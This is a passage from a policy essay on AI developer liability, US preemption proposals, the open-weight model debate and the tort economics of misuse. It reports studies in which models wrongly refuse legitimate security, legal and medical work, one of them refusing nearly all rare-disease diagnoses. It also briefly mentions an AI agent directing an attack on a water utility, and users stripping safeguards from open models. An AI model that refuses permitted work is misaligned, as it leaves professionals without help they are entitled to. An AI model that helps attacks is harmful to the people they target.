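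Perault adds that such rules would not protect consumers directly. Someone who uses AI for fraud or shares intimate images without consent is already breaking the law, and "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". He wants governments to enforce existing laws and train prosecutors to handle AI cases. He would accept new laws if evidence shows a risk and the benefits exceed the costs.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, so rules that slow those companies down or expose them to lawsuits could lower its returns. xAI named it among its investors in 2024, and 404 Media reported on the firm's funding of uncensored models. This financial interest doesn't make Perault's arguments wrong, and smaller companies do find complex rules harder to follow. But it is a reason to check his historical account, which leaves a lot out. For example, cars have to meet safety standards before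 anyone drives them, and regulators approve medicines and aircraft designs before companies can sell them.

Existing law also covers more people than the criminals Perault writes about punishing. Negligence and product liability law can apply to a company whose product helped the criminal, and the plaintiffs suing xAI rely partly on such law. Someone who thinks existing law is good enough has no obvious reason to exempt developers from part of it.

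### The White House proposal

In March 2026 the White House proposed something close to that exemption. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, is a short list of recommendations for Congress. It has no legal force, as WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The White House asks Congress to preempt many state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. In particular, it recommends that states should not be able to do any of the following:

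- regulate the development of AI
- "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it
- "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

States could still enforce general laws against developers and users, including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would also keep control over zoning for data centres and over their own use of AI. The White House opposes a new federal body to regulate AI and would rely on existing agencies and industry standards instead.

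The first and third recommendations follow the case for regulating uses fairly closely. The second would limit the regulation of uses as well. *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) suggests that the second recommendation may target laws such as Colorado's AI Act, which requires businesses to assess the risks of using AI for important decisions about hiring, lending or health care. Howard wanted governments to regulate AI in high-risk areas like these. A state that could regulate neither the model nor many of its uses would have to rely largely on general laws written before AI.

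### What the third-party clause would cover

Under the clause on third parties, a state could prosecute a stranger who used an open model to run a scam but could not fine the developer for it. The clause would not protect a developer that itself broke the law. For example, California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users in crisis. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, thinks a rule this specific would probably survive, because a company without the procedure has broken the law regardless of what any user did. The clause also probably wouldn't apply if an agent did damage that no user asked for, since there would be no unlawful third party to blame.

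Jane Doe 4's case is much harder. xAI could argue that a damages award would penalise it for her stepfather's crime. Her lawyers could answer that they are suing over xAI's own design, under the same product law that applies to other companies. The clause's wording does not settle who would win, partly because "penalize" might mean only fines by the state or might also include compensation for victims. WilmerHale and Tran both read the clause as a limit on liability in general.

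It is also unclear which general laws states could still enforce. Kraus notes that lawyers sometimes use "general applicability" for laws that don't single out a particular field. On that reading, a state could still enforce an ordinary ban on child abuse images against people who make them with AI, but Congress could override a child safety law written specifically for chatbots. Overriding such a law would conflict somewhat with President Trump's earlier executive order, which barred the framework from proposing to override lawful state AI laws that protect children.

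Tran expects state legislatures to feel the effect before courts do. Lawmakers would worry that a developer could describe a broad duty, such as monitoring how people use a model and updating its safeguards, as a penalty for what users did, so they might pass only narrow rules. Some people would welcome the clarity, but narrow rules would do little about kinds of misuse that nobody had foreseen.

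### Section 230 and the gun makers' shield

Congress has previously protected companies from liability for other people's conduct. Under Section 230, a law from 1996, courts generally can't treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. If someone posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the author but usually not the site. The law makes exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and sex trafficking.

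Section 230 fits AI models badly because it protects a company only from liability for content that someone else provided. The law counts anyone responsible for creating content "in whole or in part" as a provider of it, and a model's developer may well be partly responsible for what the model produces. Companies have been reluctant to raise the question in court. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement, OpenAI won on ordinary defamation law and didn't invoke Section 230. Tran wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet seriously tested Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text.

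The White House clause would depend on whether a third party had acted unlawfully, not on who created the content, so it could also cover a model that helped someone break into a computer. It is narrower than Section 230 in one respect, because it would limit only the states. Neither would be an obvious defence in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The family of a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot claimed that it was a defective product, and nobody had misused it to harm him.

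The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 is a closer match. It blocks most lawsuits against makers and sellers of guns over crimes that other people commit with them. But victims can still sue a seller who supplied a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and so caused the harm. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception against Remington, and its insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against US gun makers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they helped dealers break the law.

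There is also an exception for defective guns, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, the law treats that crime as the only legal cause of the injury. This turns the idea of an intervening act into a fixed rule, so courts can't ask whether the maker should have expected the crime. Under the same rule for AI, Jane Doe 4's design claim would probably fail, although a claim about how xAI advertised Grok might survive.

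A gun maker has no control over a gun after selling it, so it is more like the developer of an open-weight model than like xAI. xAI receives every request sent to Grok and can refuse it, so the case for giving it a similar shield is weaker. The White House clause doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of developer or include exceptions like those in the gun makers' shield, though Congress could add them. A separate, narrower bill would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their products.

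### Where the proposal stands in Congress

Republicans disagreed about how far to protect developers. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned to turn the framework into law, according to Saubestre's *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed* (2026), and Senator Ted Cruz supported it. But Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, end Section 230 and stop children using AI companions. It would also preserve any state law that protects children better than the bill does. Kraus presents Blackburn's draft as a sign of the disagreements the White House would face. Outside Congress, the Electronic Privacy Information Center called the framework "light on protection" in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026).

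In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. They also wanted the leading developers audited twice a year, so their draft was not simply a law on uses. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

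By September the Senate talks had moved further from the idea that the law shouldn't regulate models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on negotiations between Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were considering whether to require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, and whether to let the government block unsafe releases. The bill would still override state AI laws, so companies would face fewer state rules but stricter federal ones. The negotiators had not published the bill's text.

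Congress ran out of time to act on AI before the November elections. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus and Trump still opposed to regulation. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the elections as "essentially shut". Democrats then won control of both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write that the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but they don't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

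As of early December 2026, the third-party clause therefore remains a recommendation, and states can still hold developers liable. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the clause's supporters will have to start again with Democrats in charge of the committees.

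## The case for letting less restricted open models flourish

While Congress argued over who should answer for misuse, the Trump administration was considering limiting which open-weight models Americans could use. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days later Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models.

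Officials had considered several ways of doing this in 2025. The Commerce Department could add Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would cut off US access to their models without a licence. Security agencies could warn companies against the models. The president could also order US companies not to host Chinese models unless they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who opposed regulation stopped all these plans, but some of those officials had since left. In June 2026 a government panel approved listing the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

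### The July 2026 letter

Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Nvidia's copy lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and the Linux Foundation among the original signatories. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but soon signed, and so did Amazon and SpaceX. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it opposed a ban.

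The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban, partly because they expect open models to help defend against cyberattacks. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this surprising at a time when US officials were accusing Moonshot of using distillation to copy an Anthropic model.

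The Trump administration has not restricted open models so far. In August it finished a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release, which leaves open models unrestricted after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By November officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, Reuters reported in *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, published by The Jerusalem Post.

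### Wider access

Few organisations can afford to train an advanced model. With an open-weight model, the developer has already paid for the training, so a university or small company pays only for the computing it uses. This matters most in poorer countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI models usually run on. Organisations elsewhere can still run smaller open models on ordinary servers.

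*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face and found that their total downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of that total and American ones for 723 million. Downloads are a poor count of users, however, because automated systems may download the same model repeatedly, while a company may download it once and serve millions of customers.

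Figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many models, measure use more directly. Open models handled about 20 per cent of its traffic in mid-2025, and their share was 69.1 per cent in a later snapshot in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. But OpenRouter accounts for only about 1 per cent of spending on running AI models, and it attracts people who like to switch between them.

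The value of all this use is harder to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so it inferred them from research on open science and open-source software.

### Competition and price

The developer of a closed model decides who can sell access to it and can charge well above the cost of running it. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model if the licence allows it, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model.

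The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue compared the price and performance of open and closed models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, in a study described in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (a token is a piece of text about as long as a word), and open models cost $0.23. Open models averaged 89.6 per cent of the closed models' performance and usually caught up within 13 weeks of a closed model's release. Nagle and Yue estimated that users could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model was the better choice.

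That estimate is probably too high. It leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle admits can be large, and it applies results from one unusual marketplace to the whole industry. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter. But the difference in price is eightfold, so the savings could be large even if the estimate is well off.

Low prices also depend on companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to train. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost to developers, who seem to release open models mainly for longer-term reasons. A company that changed its strategy could keep its next model closed, but it could not take back the ones it had already released.

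### Control over data and systems

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. It can also keep using the same version for as long as it likes, retrain it, or disconnect it from the internet, as the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* points out. A customer of a closed service depends on the provider for all of this.

Courts are a good example, because they handle confidential files. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court has been moving to an internal language model since 2021. Companies can get some of this control without running the model themselves. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers that keep its data separate.

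Keeping data in-house doesn't make the model itself trustworthy. US officials worry about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, and a model could have one wherever it runs. The privacy that protects a court's files can also harm third parties, because it prevents the developer from seeing an abuser's prompts.

### Outside scrutiny

Researchers can test a closed model by sending it requests, but the developer may change or withdraw it before anyone repeats the test. If they have the model's weights, they can keep an exact copy and study what happens inside it. They can also separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the service around it. Kucherenko and colleagues studied how often models refuse lawyers' requests, and ran the models on their own computer because a remote service's filters could have distorted the results.

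Many scientists now use open-weight models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used language models for research. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 per cent of papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87.2 per cent included at least one open-weight family. Much of the recent growth came from Chinese models, and Dunivin warns against reading it as a general turn towards open science. Using a model as a research tool also differs from checking whether it is safe.

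Governments test what open models can do. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the British and American AI testing institutes published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 a week after it came out, and found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. That finding was relevant to officials considering a ban.

The letter compares open weights to open-source software, where outsiders find and fix faults. The comparison holds better for finding faults than for fixing them, because nobody can read billions of weights and correct a fault the way a programmer corrects a line of code. Most developers also withhold the training data that might explain a fault.

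### A few points of failure

If most businesses depend on two or three closed models, a breach, a fault or a government order at one company can disrupt many of them at once. This happened on a small scale in June 2026, when a US export restriction forced Anthropic to halt public access to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, as Kitson (2026) reported in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*. Access resumed on 1 July. That month the administration began to decide which companies could use the newest closed models, according to CNBC's sources in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

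An order to Anthropic could not have stopped anyone from running a model they had already downloaded. This makes the concern about depending on a few providers one of the letter's better arguments. It applies even to people who trust those providers, because the order came from the government.

Open models also have a concentration problem. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted, and for 69 per cent of new modified models in February 2026. Existing copies would still work if Alibaba stopped releasing models, but a hidden flaw in Qwen might be shared by many products.

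### Refusals that block legitimate work

An open model can refuse requests as often as a closed one, so the case for fewer restrictions needs evidence separate from the case for openness. Hartford complained in 2023 that refusals get in the way of harmless work, and researchers have since measured how often this happens.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the prompts, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was higher for two of the most useful things a defender can do, at 34.3 per cent for analysing malware and 43.8 per cent for "hardening", or closing a system's weak points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent overall and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused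 6.6 per cent.

Models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they were authorised, against 11.6 per cent of those in which they did not. When Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. They suggest the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick because attackers often make them too. The rest of the difference may be because students explained themselves more often when a request sounded dangerous.

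Kucherenko and colleagues found the same pattern in law. They gave four small open-weight models 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments and asked them to pick out the key information in each. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8 per cent of the English versions, and 69.0 per cent when the user claimed to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without that claim, so a court that needs to keep its files in-house could choose a different open model.

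The most extreme results come from medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on eight sets of biomedical questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4 per cent of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 1,115 of 1,122 requests to diagnose a rare disease from a list of symptoms. Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of the rare-disease cases and at most 0.4 per cent of the exam questions. Fable 5 was not mainly refusing questions it would have got wrong. It answered 96.6 per cent of the remaining exam questions correctly, and the other three models all correctly answered most of the questions it had refused or missed.

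Other medical tests found far fewer refusals. In *HealMed* (2026), four closed models from OpenAI and Google each refused less than 0.5 per cent of medical questions across nine languages. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Fable 5 refused three and the others refused none. So if Fable 5 blocks a doctor's question, the doctor can probably get an answer from another closed model.

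The evidence is thinner for fiction. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tested models on designing interactive stories. An OpenAI image generator refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital, and Fable 5 rejected four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content". Some refusals stopped when the researchers tried again or explained that the content was fictional.

Many of these refusals seem to come from filters around the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) examined Opus 5's responses to harmless prompts that sound harmful. A separate filter blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2 per cent. If the model were open, people running it at home would not have that filter and would get about a quarter as many wrongful refusals, even if nobody removed the refusals it learned in training.

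Developers could also make refusals more accurate. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they weigh how much an answer would help an attacker against how much it would help a defender, and consider how often legitimate users make such requests. They would base the decision on the technical content of a request, which is harder to fake than a job title.

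The studies show that refusals hinder legitimate users, but they count refusals rather than measure lost work. A student may lose only a few seconds rewording a question, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated agent responding to an attack may not be able to reword its request. The case for a less restricted open model is strongest where the work is sensitive, the data must stay in-house and the available models refuse too often. Even then, a defence lawyer needs a model that will discuss violent crimes, not one that will do anything.

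### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models can make people less safe. If a government restricts them without offering a supervised alternative, people will still want AI, and Gomes expects three results:

- Some people will use unapproved tools in secret.
- Poorer countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies.
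- Some demand will move to providers outside Western rules.

Governments will then know less about who is using AI and how.

Gomes's evidence for this is mostly indirect. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, which shows that some buyers evade controls. The case doesn't show how many buyers gave up, and a restriction can reduce risk even if some people get round it. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned public AI tools. Those staff were breaking company rules, and the figure includes organisations that only suspected such use. Neither example compares harm before and after a restriction on open weights.

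The claim about visibility is also weaker than it looks. As Gomes acknowledges, governments already can't see what people do with open models they run at home. If a restriction moved some of those people to a monitored closed service, governments could see more, but they would see less if it moved people from a supervised American host to an unsupervised foreign one.

Gomes is more convincing about models that are already public. The US tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed, because people could copy the code. A US ban on Kimi K3 would stop law-abiding American companies from using it while criminals kept their copies. But training an advanced model, unlike writing an encryption program, takes thousands of scarce chips, so governments have more chance to act before a model is released. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks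 of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right points.

Gomes claims less than the paper's title suggests. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and wants supervision to move to the hardware. AI chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a certain size, and the most capable models would run only on approved machines. Companies that distribute open models commercially would also be liable for foreseeable harm.

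Gomes complains that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act miss the most dangerous changes to a model, because removing its refusals takes so little computing. This plan would miss those changes too, because it records only large training runs.

### Interests, and how much openness the arguments need

Many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, cloud companies rent out those chips, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would otherwise pay more for closed models. But closed developers would profit from a ban. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, called the leading closed labs "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and accused them of wanting the government to remove their competition. Because both sides have a financial interest, the prices and the June shutdown are better evidence than the signatures.

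The letter's signatories say openness helps outsiders develop safeguards, and they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They don't ask for models without safeguards, so someone could sign the letter and still want every developer to train refusals into its models. However, anyone who defends open weights has to accept that some users will remove those refusals, which is part of the risk the signatories concede.

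Several of the benefits would also remain if developers held back only their most capable models. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The models that Kucherenko and colleagues tested for legal work had about 8 billion. Hospitals, courts and small companies could still use models like these and keep the privacy and low cost they offer.

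Competition among the most advanced models would suffer more. Kimi K3 alarmed American companies because it was nearly as good as their best models and much cheaper. A rule that held back such models would remove that pressure. It would also leave the most advanced work dependent on a few closed providers, where an order like the one in June does the most damage. The US could apply the rule to its own developers but not to Moonshot, so Americans might give up their open models while the Chinese ones remained available.

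## The case that developers must share the responsibility

Most of the benefits described in the open letter go to people who build or use open models, but much of the harm from misuse falls on people who do neither. Economists call this an externality, which *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998) defines as a cost that one person's action imposes on others without their consent. The usual example is a factory that saves money by pouring waste into a river, while people downstream pay for clean water.

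A developer decides how much to spend on safeguards and whether to release a model at all. If other people bear the harm from misuse, the developer will tend to spend too little on safeguards and release models too readily. Even developers that aren't greedy face this pressure, because a careful company can lose customers to a competitor that spends nothing on safety.

Tort law, which covers compensation for accidents and other wrongs, makes somebody pay after a harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it. It substitutes for a bargain that the people at risk may be unable to make with developers. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people involved will reach an efficient deal by themselves. In theory, then, the people at risk could pay developers to take more care. But Jane Doe 4 could hardly have bargained with xAI over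 a photograph that her stepfather had not yet uploaded.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that tort law should do justice and keep the total cost of accidents low, including what people spend to prevent them. When several people could each have prevented an accident, he would hold liable the one who could have done so at the lowest cost. Schäfer and Schönenberger, who summarise the argument, call this person the "cheapest cost avoider". It may be the injurer, the victim or a third party.

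Sometimes the victim is best placed to prevent the harm. In September 2026, a security executive told a Senate hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker to the network that controls the utility's equipment and tried thousands of password combinations (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, which costs almost nothing. If developers had to pay for every attack regardless of the victim's precautions, utilities would have less reason to take them. Many legal systems therefore reduce or refuse compensation to careless victims.

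A child in a photograph can't take precautions like that. Her family could try to keep every picture of her away from the internet and from untrustworthy relatives, but a filter on Grok would protect her and everyone else at once.

The cheapest cost avoider, however, is usually the malicious user, who can prevent the harm by not causing it. Taken alone, Calabresi's test supports Hartford's view that users should answer for what they do. To justify making developers liable too, critics of developers need to show that liability often fails to deter malicious users.

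### Users who cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986), an economist at Harvard Law School, explains how liability can fail to deter people who are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay the full amount a court orders. He imagines someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person can't lose more than $30,000, so a possible judgment of $100,000 deters them no more than one of $30,000. They will tend to take too many risks and too little care.

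They also have less reason to buy insurance. If they insured themselves for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes this problem from that of the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court. An anonymous hacker with little money may be both hard to bring to court and unable to pay the damages.

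One of Shavell's remedies is to make someone else liable too, as the law often does with employers when their employees cause harm. This reduces risk if the other party has assets to lose and can control the person who might cause the harm. xAI meets both conditions. The developer of an open-weight model may have the assets, but it has little control over users after release.

### A worked example

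Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that an attack on a company's computers earns the user $20,000 and does $2 million of harm. The user owns $50,000, and the police catch one attacker in ten. A court can take only the $50,000, so the user's expected damages are $5,000. The attack earns four times as much, so liability doesn't deter it. A user who could pay the full $2 million would face expected damages of $200,000 and would have good reason not to attack.

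Courts could award higher damages to make up for the attackers who escape, but that would change nothing here because the user has only $50,000. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that if only half of victims sue and recover, doubling the damages restores the right incentive. In this example, courts would have to multiply the damages by ten, to $20 million.

Better policing would help more, because the expected damages would exceed the $20,000 gain if the police caught more than four attackers in ten. Prison could also deter the user, even if the police caught only one in ten, as long as the user feared the sentence more than losing another $150,000. Shavell recommends criminal penalties for people with too little money to fear a lawsuit, but points out that these penalties are costly to impose. The case for developer liability therefore gets weaker as the authorities get better at tracing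 and punishing users.

Suppose the developer expects five such attacks, which would do $10 million of harm in total. A $1 million safeguard would cut them to three and so prevent $4 million of harm. Society would gain $3 million overall, but a developer free of liability would pay the $1 million and receive none of the benefit. It might buy the safeguard to protect its reputation or because its staff care about the victims, but it would have no direct financial reason to. The White House's proposal to shield developers would leave them in this position under state law.

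The safeguard costs $500,000 for each attack it prevents, which is far more than the $20,000 the user would give up by not attacking, but only a quarter of the harm an attack would cause. Among the people whom liability could influence, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider.

### Negligence or strict liability

The law has two main ways to make the developer pay. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. By Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 formula, a person who skips a precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident and *L* is the loss. In the example, the precaution costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of expected loss, so a developer that skips it is negligent. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

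The table compares the results on the assumption that a negligent developer would owe damages for all five attacks. It omits the small sums that victims could collect from users.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the safeguard | Developer's expected cost with it | Harm left to victims if the developer buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $1 million | $6 million |
| Negligence | $10 million | $1 million | $6 million |
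| Strict liability | $10 million | $7 million | $0 |

Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to buy the safeguard, but strict liability also affects whether it releases the model. Suppose the model is worth $5 million to its users, and they pay the developer that full amount. Under negligence, the developer buys the $1 million safeguard, keeps $4 million and releases the model, even though the remaining attacks do $6 million of harm. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm and would lose $2 million, so it keeps the model private. This is the better result because releasing the model would do more harm than good.

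Under strict liability, a court also does not have to decide how a reasonable AI developer would have behaved. The developer has to find the best precautions itself, and it usually knows its model better than a judge does. Calabresi and Hirschoff favored a form of strict liability, based on the cheapest cost avoider, over Hand's formula.

Negligence works better for small developers, though. If the developer has only $3 million, it will probably go bankrupt under strict liability whether three attacks succeed or five, so it has little reason to buy the safeguard. Under negligence it can spend $1 million on the safeguard and keep the other $2 million. This is why Shavell finds that being judgment-proof does less to weaken people's incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability.

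### When users can remove the safeguard

The example so far assumes that the safeguard stays in place. If the developer publishes the weights and nine in ten attackers remove the safeguard, it will prevent only a tenth as much harm, or $0.4 million, which is less than the $1 million it costs. With these figures, the safeguard stops being worth its cost once more than three in four attackers remove it.

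If a safeguard would cost more than the harm it could be expected to prevent, a developer that left it out would not be negligent under Hand's formula. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm from attacks, but it wouldn't make the safeguard worth buying. The developer could reduce the harm only by delaying, limiting or cancelling the release. A victim could argue that the release itself was negligent, but the court would then have to weigh everything good and bad that people might do with the model.

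Full liability can also deter developers from releasing models that would benefit the public overall. Suppose releasing a model brings the public $50 million of benefits and $10 million of expected harm, leaving it $40 million better off. The developer gives the model away and earns nothing, but under full liability it would expect to owe $10 million, so it would keep the model private.

This happens because giving a model away creates an externality too, a benefit the developer can't collect. If a developer has to pay for all the harm and receives none of the benefit, it will release too little, just as one that pays for none of the harm will release too much. A closed developer can charge its users, so if it earned $12 million from the same model, it could pay for the harm and keep $2 million.

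American courts may already make a similar distinction between private and public benefits. *The Domain of Torts*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts weigh benefits against harms only when the public gains. Someone who imposes an unusual risk on others purely for private benefit has to pay for the harm, however large that benefit is.

### What this implies for free open models

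Exempting every free model from liability would go too far. If the model in the example produced only $5 million in benefits, it would do more harm than good, but an exempt developer would have no financial reason to keep it private. The exemption would allow this harmful release as well as the beneficial one in the original example, while full liability would stop both.

A university or a hobbyist may get little in return for giving a model away, but companies such as Nvidia profit from open models indirectly. Because these companies can collect some of the benefits of a free model, though not all, they could pay for some of the harm.

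Publishers of free weights could therefore be liable for careless choices before release, such as training an image model on abuse images or advertising a text model to fraudsters, but not for everything that strangers later do. Strict liability better suits a company that sells access to the same model, because it can monitor use and include the cost of harm in its price. Some victims could then sue only the user. Shavell mentions the public funds that compensate people hit by uninsured drivers, and governments could set up something similar for AI.

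*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) includes this idea among three approaches to harm from AI agents. The "stick" is ordinary liability. The "carrot" protects companies from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and publish information about their systems. The "net" is a fund that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. In the worked example, the net would help victims after an attack but give the developer no reason to buy the safeguard, unless developers paid into the fund according to the risks they created.

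### Insurance and regulation

Governments could require developers or hosts to carry liability insurance, as most US states require of car owners. A company would then pay for expected harm through its premiums, even if it couldn't afford the damages itself. Shavell found that this works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge them accordingly. If insurers can't, the requirement can make things worse, because a fully insured company loses nothing by being careless.

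An insurer could check whether a hosting company monitors its users, but it would struggle to predict what strangers will do with a published model. Compulsory insurance would also fail to cover most attackers, because criminals are unlikely to buy it and courts may refuse to enforce insurance contracts that cover deliberate wrongdoing.

Requirements like these can also stop people with few assets from doing worthwhile things, as Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage, but whose expected damage is only $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. A rule requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude some people who would gladly pay the $100,000. A small research group that publishes a model could face the same problem.

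The alternative is to regulate safety directly, before any harm occurs. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two using four questions:

- Do the people who create the risk know more about it than the government does?
- Could they pay for the harm?
- Would anyone sue them?
- How much would each system cost to run?

Developers usually know their own models better than officials do, which favours liability. Malicious users often can't pay and may never face a lawsuit, which favours regulation. Large developers can pay for most harms and are easier to find, but a catastrophe could bankrupt them. Another advantage of liability is that courts need to act only when someone has been harmed, while regulators also have to inspect safe companies. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both together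 is generally best, because regulators lack information and wrongdoers sometimes escape paying.

### Advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity

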